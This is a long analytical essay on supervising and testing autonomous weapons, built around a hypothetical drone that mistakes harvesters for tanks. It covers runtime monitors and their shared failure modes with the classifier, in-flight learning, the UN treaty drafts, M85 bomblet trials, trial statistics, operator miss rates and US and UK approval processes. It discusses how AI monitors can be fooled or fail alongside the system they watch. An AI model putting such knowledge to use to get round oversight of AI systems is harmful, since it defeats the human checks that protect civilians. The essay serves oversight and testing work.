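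The drone has to break off the attack before it messages the supervisor. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds and the drone 0.3 seconds to respond, the drone covers 20 m in that time, so an alarm is early enough if the drone is still at least 170 m from the harvester. The supervisor with one drone needed 10.6 seconds, in which the drone would cover 424 m. A monitor also works when jamming has cut the radio link. After breaking off, the drone should not attack the same object again until the supervisor has looked at the picture and allowed the attack.

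### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold catches more errors but also breaks off more attacks on the right target. The table gives illustrative figures for three threshold settings, using the earlier example of 10,000 attacks, 50 of them on the wrong target.

| Threshold | Wrong attacks stopped | Correct attacks broken off | Correct attacks lost for each wrong one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
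| High | 15 | 50 | 3 |
| Medium | 30 | 398 | 13 |
| Low | 45 | 1,492 | 33 |

The averages in the last column understate how many correct attacks are lost for each wrong one prevented as the threshold is tightened. Going from high to medium prevents 15 more wrong attacks but loses 348 more correct ones, about 23 for each wrong attack prevented. Going from medium to low prevents another 15 but loses 1,094 more correct ones, about 73 for each. A commander might accept letting 23 tanks escape to save one harvester near a village, but not 73 on an open front line, so the setting should depend on where the weapon is used.

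A monitor looks much better as a replacement for a lost radio link. In the earlier example, jamming left 20 wrong attacks without supervision. A drone that always aborted would have stopped all 20, but also 3,980 correct attacks. A monitor at the medium setting would have stopped 12 of the 20 and about 159 correct attacks.

These rates hold only while conditions resemble those in which engineers set the threshold. After the first snowfall, the monitor may classify nearly every picture as unusual, and the drones would abort most of their attacks. Although the monitor would be working as intended, someone in the unit would soon want to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. A standard should therefore name who may do either and require a record each time.

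### When the monitor and the classifier fail together

A monitor measures how unusual a picture is, not whether the label is right. A lorry full of fleeing families may look exactly like the army lorries in the training pictures, and a tank captured by the drone's own side may look exactly like the enemy tanks in them. On the road with 980 farm vehicles, each vehicle may resemble some training picture even though the mix of traffic has changed. The monitor would give no warning in any of these cases.

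The monitor can also fail on the same inputs as the classifier, because many monitors use the classifier's own features. Training shapes those features to separate the labels on the list, and may discard whatever would distinguish a harvester from a tank. Both might have a large body and a long thin part, which on the harvester is the pipe that unloads grain. If training keeps only these features, the monitor measures a small distance between the harvester and the tanks and raises no alarm. An enemy who designs a pattern to fool the classifier can also try it against a monitor built on the same features.

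An independent monitor would use different information, such as a heat sensor, a measured length or a map of where the harvest is under way. It should also run on separate hardware, for the same reason that the stop command should not pass through the computer that chose the target.

The value of a monitor also depends on whether it catches the wrong attacks that supervisors miss. The supervisors in the earlier example let 15 of the 50 wrong attacks go ahead. If the medium setting caught 60% of those, 6 would remain. If it caught only objects so strange that supervisors would have stopped the attack anyway, 15 would remain. Adding the two success rates would be misleading, so testers have to try the monitor and the supervisors on the same attacks.

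### Learning during use

A weapon could also keep learning after launch, which makes supervision harder because nobody has tested the updated classifier. Suppose the drone's software treats every attack that the supervisor doesn't stop as confirmation that the target was a tank. If the supervisor fails to stop an attack on a harvester, the software will rate the next harvester as more likely to be a tank. The console then shows higher confidence as the classifier becomes less accurate. If the drones share what they learn, one supervisor's mistake changes the classifier on every drone in the fleet.

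Under the December 2025 draft, the system must not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft doesn't define mission parameters. They clearly include the area and duration of the search, and probably the type of target. But a drone ordered to attack tanks on ten kilometres of road for forty minutes could learn to misidentify harvesters as tanks without any change to those orders. Its maker could argue that the learning had changed how the software applied the parameters, but not the parameters themselves.

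According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the group adopted its report that it understands the clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection and navigation. A ban on all learning in flight would be too broad, since a drone doesn't become more likely to hit a harvester by learning how the wind affects it. But the phrase "within mission parameters" doesn't distinguish this kind of learning from learning that changes what the drone attacks.

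A more exact rule would forbid any change, while the weapon is active, to the components that identify, select and engage targets. Testers could check this by computing a short code from the stored classifier before launch and comparing it with one computed during the flight or from a recovered drone. The rule would also have to cover any data the classifier uses, such as a store of recent pictures, because a drone that compares new objects with its last ten targets can change its behaviour while the classifier's stored numbers stay the same.

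The exception for human intervention is also a weak safeguard. A supervisor who approves an update in flight cannot know which harvesters it will affect. Instead, the drone can record sensor data during the mission, and engineers can retrain the model afterward and test it before anyone uses it.

### Demands for predictability and explainability

An earlier version of the Geneva text asked states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. Human Rights Watch objected when the December draft left this out. The July 2026 draft restored the four requirements, but the final report dropped them again. The ICRC had argued that they put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, together with a prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

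Many of the objections in the September debate were about how much predictability and reliability the text should require. Australia said the important thing was that a weapon be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment, and supported a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore agreed, noting that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text set. Ukraine wanted to keep both criteria because any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon anyway. The United Nations transcript records these positions.

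When a weapon uses a learned classifier, "predictable" can mean that users can foresee its response to each target, or only that they can foresee its error rate. An officer who knows the rules of the ship's gun can predict how it will respond to a particular aircraft. The drone's commander can at best predict a rate, such as 50 wrong attacks in 10,000. At that rate, if 20 drones make five attacks each, the chance that at least one attack hits the wrong target is about 39%, provided that conditions match the trials and the errors are unrelated. Under Australia's test, this might be predictable enough for an attack on a remote airfield. It would hardly satisfy the ICRC, which holds that users must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. A text that requires predictability without saying which kind would leave this dispute open.

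The United Kingdom wanted the explainability requirement to concern the people who decide on a weapon's development and use. An explanation for the supervisor might be a highlight over the part of the picture that contributed most to the label. If the highlight covers the harvester's unloading pipe, the supervisor can see that the software has treated the pipe as a gun barrel. But the highlight is itself a software estimate, and reading it takes up some of the 16.25 seconds available. Testers could show supervisors the same recorded attacks with and without the highlight and count how many errors they recognise in time. If supervisors don't recognise more errors with the highlight, it may be useful only to engineers.

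The United Kingdom also questioned the word "traceable". It said that the technical meaning is being able to reconstruct the software's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. After a strike on the harvester, investigators would need the software version, the picture, the raw scores and the monitor's result. This record could show whether other drones are about to make the same mistake. A drone that destroys itself in the attack has to send the record before impact. Jamming that cuts off the supervisor would therefore also keep the record from investigators, unless someone recovers a surviving memory chip from the wreck.

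## How to test the supervisor and the stop function

A good trial exposes errors before they cause a wrong strike. Testers write down the claim, choose the conditions, insert faults, measure the results, calculate how much confidence the results justify, and list what the trials left out. The M85, a cluster munition, shows what happens when these steps go wrong.

### A bomblet that passed its tests

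The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter. It should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off. Many states that owned it claimed that fewer than 1% failed to explode, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. After Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, surveyed places where the bomblets had landed. At the three sites with enough evidence for a firm figure, 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the bomblets had failed to explode.

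The survey has weaknesses. The researchers could choose only among sites where someone had reported unexploded bomblets, and they had to infer the number of shells from debris because Israel had not released its firing data. But if only 1% of bomblets failed, fewer than one shell in 5,000 would leave five or more duds, so the choice of sites can hardly explain the gap. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly. Israel has also made an older M85 without self-destruction, as Human Rights Watch notes, so the team photographed each dud to tell the two versions apart. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved*, no newer bomblet has disproved the study's core findings, though the organisation also published the study and defends the treaty ban on cluster munitions.

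In 2006 Norway tested its own M85s more thoroughly than it had tested any cluster munition before. Its army fired 192 shells at a gravel field fitted with sensors and counted 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, a rate of 1.11%, or about a tenth of the rate in Lebanon.

### Writing the claim

For the drone that mistakes harvesters for tanks, a claim might be that, in daylight on farmland, a trained supervisor overseeing two drones prevents at least 80% of attacks on wrong targets and stops no more than 5% of attacks on right ones. Unlike "effective supervision", this claim is specific enough for a test to show that a weapon doesn't meet it.

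The claim must also define failure. Some sources gave the M85 a rate of 0.06% by counting only "hazardous" duds, meaning fully armed ones. In an example from King and colleagues, 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed, so the failure rate is 7% but the "hazardous" rate is 0.7%. Unarmed duds are also dangerous. When Norwegian researchers put unarmed M85s from the 2006 trial in a cement mixer for up to half an hour, 19.4% exploded.

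A drone manufacturer could mislead in the same way by counting as failures only the stop commands that the drone received and ignored, leaving out those that never arrived. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a better definition of failure, which includes human error, faulty human–machine interaction, jamming and decoys among the causes.

A low error rate can still mean many errors when a weapon is used on a large scale. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the cluster munitions fired at southern Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds even if only 1% had failed. The claim should therefore include the number of wrong strikes the army expects at its planned scale of use.

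### Choosing the conditions

In the Norwegian tests, 0.92% of the bomblets failed with a weaker propellant charge, which met Norway's limit of 1%, and 1.47% failed with a stronger charge. The average of 1.11% therefore depended on how many shells the army fired with each charge. British and Israeli guns can use an even stronger charge.

A drone's figures could mislead in the same way. If supervisors stop 99% of wrong dives in clear air and 40% in smoke, a trial with 90 wrong dives in clear air and 10 in smoke would average 93%. Testers should report each condition separately and base the claim on the worst condition that the army wants it to cover.

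Three kinds of light, three of weather, three densities of traffic, two states of the radio link and two workloads make 108 combinations of test conditions. Running 29 trials of each, the smallest number that could support a claim of 90% success, would take 3,132 trials. Armies will have to run most combinations in a simulator and flight-test only those they expect to be hardest. The people who try to deceive the weapon should help choose those combinations, because the manufacturer has little reason to look for conditions in which its product fails.

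### Inserting faults

Norway tested the M85 on a gravel field, which suited its main fuze because that fuze needs a hard impact. The fuze worked so often that the self-destruct mechanism came into play in only 35 of the 9,408 drops. It worked in 26 of those and failed in 9, a failure rate of 26%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie between about 12% and 43%. Without the self-destruct mechanism, the dud rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. The army therefore learned very little from thousands of drops about the backup, which mattered more in Lebanon.

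The stop function is a backup, so supervisors would rarely need it in ordinary trials. If a drone picks the wrong target once in every 200 attacks, 1,000 test dives would give supervisors about five errors to stop. Testers therefore have to create errors, using drones without live warheads.

| Fault | How testers create it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Altered software labels a mock harvester "tank" | The drone turns away in time |
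| Lost link | A jammer cuts the signal ten seconds into the dive | The drone follows its default |
| Old picture | The video arrives two seconds late | The console warns the supervisor and moves the deadline mark |
| Rejected command | The drone carries an expired key | The console reports the rejection at once |
| Frozen computer | Testers halt the computer that chose the target | The stop command still works |
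| Two errors together | A second drone dives at a bus | Both drones turn away in time |

Testers should record the time of each step on synchronised clocks so that they can tell a slow supervisor from a slow communications link. Errors that nobody noticed count as failures. The results must also include any correct attacks that the same supervisors stopped by mistake during that shift.

### How many trials are enough

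Suppose the stop mechanism fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that a mechanism with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of such a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the army needs 299 trials without a failure, and more if any trial fails. King and colleagues give the figures for 1% and 0.1%, and the same method gives those for 10%.

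| To claim a failure rate below | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

A 95% confidence level means that a mechanism bad enough to make the claim false would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that a passing mechanism is good also depends on how many bad ones manufacturers submit, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

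Even a good weapon can fail the test. A mechanism that fails 0.5% of the time, half the rate a 1% claim allows, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. If the army plans 773 trials and allows three failures, the same mechanism passes about 46% of the time. Manufacturers of good weapons therefore have a reason to want more trials.

The army must fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. King and colleagues describe continuing a test after a failure until the results meet the requirement for a larger sample, but this weakens the test. Suppose a mechanism fails exactly 1% of the time, and testers extend the test from 299 trials to 473 after one failure and to 628 after two. The chance that it passes at some point rises from 5% to about 9%, and further extensions would raise it more.

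### Independence and simulated trials

The formula assumes that trials are independent, like separate coin tosses. If one drone dives 299 times at the same harvester on the same afternoon, the army learns a lot about that harvester in that light but almost nothing about others. Replaying one recording to the same classifier 299 times counts as a single trial, because the software gives the same answer to the same picture.

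Results from the same person are also alike. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar one person's results are. If ρ is 0.1, ten supervisors who each face 30 errors produce 300 results, but these give only about as much information as 77 independent ones. A hundred supervisors who each face three errors produce the same number of results, with as much information as 250 independent ones. Armies should therefore test more people rather than the same people more often.

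Simulated trials cost little and can vary the weather, the angle and the traffic thousands of times, but they can expose only failures that the simulator's designers built in. If the designers assumed that the radio link survives a steep dive, no number of runs will show that the antenna loses the satellite. Simulated results are evidence about the weapon only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

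Live trials can check the simulator's predictions. Suppose a simulator predicts that 1% of stops will fail, and the army flies 60 of the simulated dives for real. If four stops fail, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, since a true rate of 1% would produce four or more failures in 60 trials only about 0.3% of the time. The army would then have to correct the simulator and rerun the trials. If no stop fails, the simulator has passed one check, but 60 clean trials by themselves only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%.

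A software update also makes earlier test results less reliable. The US directive requires new tests after changes to check that critical safety features have not got worse, and calls for simulation whenever feasible. Simulation is a sensible way to find new faults quickly, but supervisors also need fresh trials with each new version.

### Rare errors and the people who look for them

Supervisors who know that a trial is under way will watch more closely than usual, so testers should slip errors into ordinary exercises over several months and tell supervisors that this will happen but not when. Some errors should come in the last hour of a long shift, some when the supervisor has the most drones that the army will allow per person, and some during busy periods with radio traffic and questions from headquarters. Each supervisor should meet each kind of error only once or twice, since someone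 who has already seen the mock harvester will recognise it.

Testers should also report how results vary between supervisors. If nine supervisors catch 95% of errors and a tenth catches 45%, the average is still 90%, even though the tenth misses more than half.

The share of attacks that are errors matters just as much, because rare errors may be easier to miss. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background, rather like screeners checking luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

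Later work found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped images of breast cancers into the normal work of expert radiologists, and also showed the radiologists the same images in a test set with many cancers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, they missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the test set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners are susceptible too, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

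People miss extremely rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches in which players had to find illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A drone that makes 50 wrong attacks in 10,000 has an error rate of 0.5%, which lies between those two frequencies.

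One challenge to this research is that people may miss rare targets because they answer too fast. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people caught when they could correct their last answer. A second look could therefore help a supervisor who dismisses a harvester at the start of a 16-second dive, but only while the drone can still turn away. Haste does not explain every miss, though. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses mainly to drifting attention. The chance to correct an answer would not help a supervisor whose mind had wandered and who had never looked at the target.

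The comparison with weapons is limited because most of these people searched still pictures for as long as they liked, whereas a drone's supervisor watches a moving scene under time pressure. The console also marks the object the drone has chosen, so the supervisor has to judge it but not find it. That may make the effect smaller, but the loss of attention could be just as bad or worse.

A trial full of errors will therefore make the supervisors look better than they would be in the field. If they missed 10% of errors in such a trial, they would miss 25% in the field if the ratio from the breast cancer study applied, and 43% if the ratio from Wolfe and colleagues did. Neither ratio comes from a study of weapons, so an army would have to measure its own.

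This is feasible for some weapons. Suppose one attack in 200 is an error and each attack takes two minutes to watch. A supervisor would have to watch about 600 attacks, or 20 hours of recordings, to see three errors. A hundred supervisors would see 300 errors in 2,000 hours, which is a lot of work but far cheaper than flying the attacks. For a drone with only five errors in 10,000 attacks, each supervisor would need 200 hours, so testers would probably have to measure detection at several higher error rates and use the trend to estimate it at the real rate.

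Armies could also try to reduce the effect, though this is hard. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets among the real ones, with feedback, reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the inserted targets were the same kind as the real ones. Supervisors who practise on fake harvesters might get better at spotting harvesters but not ambulances. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* indicates that inserted test cases did no better than having two people check each picture.

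If an army regularly inserts errors to keep its supervisors alert, its trial results hold only while it continues to do so. Any claim based on those results should therefore include the schedule of inserted errors as a condition.

### Combining the results

Suppose trials give four figures for wrong attacks. Supervisors detect 0.90 of them. They send the stop command in time for 0.95 of those they detect. The radio link delivers 0.97 of those commands, and the mechanism works in 0.999 of the cases where a command arrives. Multiplying gives

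0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.999 = 0.83

The mechanism is nearly perfect, yet 17% of wrong attacks go ahead. The table shows what happens when one figure changes.

| Change | Wrong attacks that go ahead, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 171 |
| Mechanism works every time | 171 |
| Link delivers 0.99 | 154 |
| Commands in time 0.99 | 137 |
| Detection 0.95 | 125 |
| Detection 0.75, with errors as rare as in the field | 310 |

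Showing that the mechanism works 99.9% of the time takes at least 2,995 trials, while showing 99% takes at least 299. If it worked 99% of the time instead of 99.9%, the share of wrong attacks stopped would fall by less than one percentage point. An army with a limited budget should therefore test the mechanism only to the 99% level and spend the savings on its supervisors. This doesn't apply to a weapon without a radio link, which depends entirely on its own mechanism.

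Multiplying the figures is exact only if each is measured on the attacks that got through the previous step, under the same conditions. Testers who measure each step in a separate trial can't tell whether the failures overlap. Smoke, for example, can make a supervisor both miss an error and respond late. If the four figures are averages over the same set of attacks and the failures overlap completely, 90% of wrong attacks stop. If they never overlap, 82% do. Overlap changes the result only moderately, and in this example mostly raises it.

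Averages measured under the wrong conditions are much more misleading. If jamming reduces the share of commands that reach the drones from 97% to 60%, and the drones continue when they lose the link, only 51% of wrong attacks stop.

Overlapping failures are far more dangerous where one part is supposed to back up another. If two stop mechanisms each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If they share a battery that dies in 0.5% of cases, both fail at least 50 times in 10,000. The M85 bomblet had this flaw, because neither its impact fuze nor its self-destruct mechanism can work unless the bomblet has armed. In the Norwegian trial, 95 of the 104 duds had not armed fully. Until trials show otherwise, testers should assume that a backup, including a runtime monitor, will fail along with the part it backs up.

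The safest check is to run some trials of the whole chain, with real supervisors, a real link and inserted errors. These trials are expensive because a system so far from perfect needs many inserted errors to prove its stop rate. A system that really stops 83% of wrong attacks would have only about an even chance of proving the 80% claim with 500 inserted errors. A state that wants proof with fewer trials must either accept a lower figure or demand a better system.

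### Stating what the trials left out

The test report should end with a list of untested conditions, in terms a commander can use. For the drone, the list might include snow, more than two drones per supervisor, shifts longer than eight hours, and simultaneous jamming of the radio link and satellite navigation. Each item should become an operating limit until someone tests it. If the Norwegian results had come with such a list, it would have included soft ground, thick vegetation and stronger charges.

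Users who see only the headline figure may take less care. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that British forces in Iraq were less careful with the M85 because of its promised low failure rate.

### The American rules and the office that applies them

The US directive requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must consider adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Before fielding, senior officials verify that trials have shown the weapon's controls and the operators' training allow appropriate human judgment. They also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

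The directive contains almost no numbers. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't set any. Nor does it specify how many errors testers should insert when they test supervisors, or how rare those errors should be. Much therefore depends on DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. It oversees the standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for major programmes and decides when a changed weapon needs more tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included test failures of the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

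In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the order cut the office's 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services also have their own test teams, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) points out, but those teams belong to the services that want the weapons.

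The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff took on more programmes, some of them outside their expertise, and for about two months they lost access to test data that a contractor managed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), staffing recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, but gaps in electronic warfare expertise remained. Examiners need that expertise to judge whether a stop command will still work under jamming.

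The list of programmes had shrunk from 265 in a single year, though some had left it because they had ended, merged or finished testing, not because of the cuts. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a faster buying route, and its staff feared that the services might use that route to avoid legally required tests. GAO identified a risk but no case in which a defective weapon had reached troops.

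The office's staff shortage adds to older problems. In its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E described gaps in the open-air ranges available for testing long-range, networked attacks. In December 2025, GAO recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's test policies, such as involving testers in planning how to buy a weapon. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Two Democratic critics of the cuts wrote in an August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the recommendations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress has required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

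The office has also removed its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The letter argues that these reports were all unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version. DOT&E's reporting for the 2013 fiscal year made public the lasting gaps in Patriot training.

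## Approving a weapon and checking it in service

Trial results protect people only if someone who can refuse the weapon reads them. For the tank-hunting drone, that could be the official who signs the contract, the lawyer who reviews its legality, or the senior people who approve it for army use. Once it is in service, each unit's commander decides how many drones a supervisor watches and for how long.

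### Supervision in the contract

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical purchase into six phases, in which the military assesses what it needs, specifies technical requirements, looks for suppliers, selects one, manages the contract, and reviews the result. The military has to include supervision in the second phase, when its task is to write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable". If the drone's stop command runs through the computer that picks targets, adding a separate receiver after delivery may mean redesigning the drone.

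A contract requirement that "the operator shall be able to supervise the weapon effectively" would not meet that standard. The contract could instead require the drone to show its chosen target at least five seconds before it dives, and to turn away within 0.3 seconds of receiving a stop command. A manufacturer may refuse to guarantee that supervisors will stop 80% of wrong attacks, because the result also depends on the army's soldiers. The army can make the 80% figure an acceptance test, and take delivery only if its own supervisors reach it after the manufacturer's training course.

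The contract also determines what the army can find out. Goussac and Boulanin suggest using it to make suppliers share the documents that legal reviewers need, and to provide for repeated reviews as the software changes. They also want states to keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. For the drone, the army could keep a set of harvester pictures that the manufacturer never sees, since a classifier may score well only because its makers trained it on the test pictures.

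Fast purchases make this harder. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative of 2023 set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the department's policies on responsible AI work on that timetable. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, run by the state initiative Brave1. A unit that orders ten drones there will not write a specification for them, so any supervision requirement would have to be a condition for listing products on the marketplace. Ukraine reportedly puts products through a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets them, but few details are public.

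Ukraine has good reason to hurry, because an opponent can counter a new drone within months. Goussac and Boulanin argue that buying in quick, repeated steps can even clarify who is responsible, if the state builds accountability into each decision. This seems right only if the person responsible for a step can still refuse it.

### What a legal review can judge

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own directive on autonomous weapons also requires legal reviews.

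Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol doesn't define "new". A state could therefore treat a drone with a retrained classifier as the weapon it has already reviewed. Stop Killer Robots also had to defend the duty's legal status at the March session of the UN talks. Its statement, *Box IV* (2026), objected to introductory words that presented weapons reviews as additional to states' legal obligations.

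Supervision is hard to review because it depends on what people do later. A lawyer can't know whether a commander will give each supervisor eight drones two years from now. But the words "some or all circumstances" allow a conditional answer. The lawyer could find the drone lawful with two drones per supervisor over a front line that civilians have left, and unlawful with eight per supervisor over a farming district. The lawyer can judge a stated arrangement for supervision but can't ensure that anyone keeps to it. Commanders will know the conditions only if someone writes them into orders, and commanders still have to take precautions in each attack.

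The reviewer's file should include results from the trials of supervisors, because the classifier's accuracy at labelling pictures isn't enough to judge supervision. A reviewer should give little weight to simulated results that nobody has checked against live dives. Stop Killer Robots went further, warning that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, but that is too sweeping. Reviewers could also work through the air, land and sea scenarios, and the accompanying legal questions, in a field manual from the UN's disarmament research institute.

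Lawyers may have little time to review a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum signed by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in September 2026 gives them ten days to review a counter-drone weapon. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that he has since issued a corrected version, so the details may have changed. Ten days may be enough for an interceptor similar to one the lawyers already know. For a weapon with a learned classifier, most of the work is collecting evidence, and the ten days start only when the reviewers have the information they require. Whether the deadline does harm depends on whether that information includes trials of supervisors.

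### Senior review in the United States

The US directive adds a policy review, which the tank-hunting drone would have to pass twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the review.

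At the first stage, the officials examine a design and a set of plans. The Department of Defense requires them to verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second stage, they need demonstrations. The console must give trained operators clear feedback and clear deactivation procedures, and a monitoring regime must be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data inputs or how units use the weapon.

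The military service that wants a weapon submits it to these officials. If the service asks, a working group advises on whether the weapon needs the review. If the service believes an exemption applies, it should document this before development and again before fielding. A drone that needs a person to choose every target is exempt, as long as it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A software update that added such a mode would end the exemption.

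In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review. The directive sets no end date for a waiver. The services still have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews, so a lawyer should have reviewed even a drone that skipped the senior review.

There appears to be no public count of the weapons that have gone through the senior review or the waivers the Pentagon has granted. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that nobody had reported an American deployment of an offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly ruled one out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review is strict, lenient or almost unused. An annual count of submissions, refusals and waivers would help and reveal little about any particular weapon.

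The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of June 2026 and yearly reviews after that, so parts of the 2023 text may already be out of date. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth has created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. He also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which was still taking shape in December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The services will need to know which of these offices can refuse to approve a weapon.

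### The British approach

According to Goussac and Boulanin, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI, so it would cover both the drone and a program that only sorts photographs. In response, each of the ministry's commands and component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that the organisation has the right processes and policies.

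The British rule is broader than the American one because it exempts no weapon for being defensive or semi-autonomous. But it has an officer check a command's processes, whereas the American rule has an official approve or refuse a particular drone. If a drone later attacks a harvester, a good process doesn't show who accepted the risk.

In November 2025 the ministry also launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, a common platform that tests AI models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It could help the army compare classifiers from competing manufacturers. But a test of the model alone can't show whether a supervisor would notice its mistakes.

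Britain's 2024 procurement model makes checks in service more important. It allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, and it favours delivering a minimum version quickly and improving it in use. The drone that soldiers fly in its third year may be very different from the first version, so an approval has to state which version it covers.

### An approval record for the drone

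A short document can cover all of this. The record below is invented, but its figures are consistent with the earlier claim that supervisors of two drones stop at least 80% of wrong attacks and at most 5% of correct ones.

| Requirement | Threshold | Evidence | Who signs | What ends it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors stop wrong attacks in time | At least 80% | Simulated shifts with one error in 200 attacks and realistic link losses: 510 of 600 stopped | Head of testing | Retraining, a new camera, or more than two drones per supervisor |
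| Supervisors seldom stop correct attacks | At most 5% | The same shifts: 3,582 of 119,400 stopped, or 3% | Head of testing | The same |
| The drone obeys a stop command that reaches it | Fails less than 1% of the time | 773 trials, two failures | Chief engineer | New flight software, receiver or fuze |
| A drone without a link starts no new attacks | Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 trials under jamming, no failures | Chief engineer | A new kind of enemy jamming |
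| Use within the limits is lawful | No unlawful use foreseen | Written legal review | Legal adviser | A new target type or region |
| Supervisors know this version's errors | All have passed the course | Training records | Unit commander | A new software version |

Under the conditions of use, units may fly the drone only in daylight, over farmland without snow, with at least 2 km of visibility, for at most 40 minutes over ten kilometres of road. One supervisor may watch at most two drones, for at most eight hours. The approval ends after twelve months even if nothing has changed.

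The simulated shifts take the most work. Each of 100 supervisors watched 1,200 recorded attacks, six of them errors, which took 40 hours per person at two minutes an attack. Because one person's six results tend to be similar, the 600 errors provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. That is still enough to support the claim of 80%, since the true figure is very likely above 82%.

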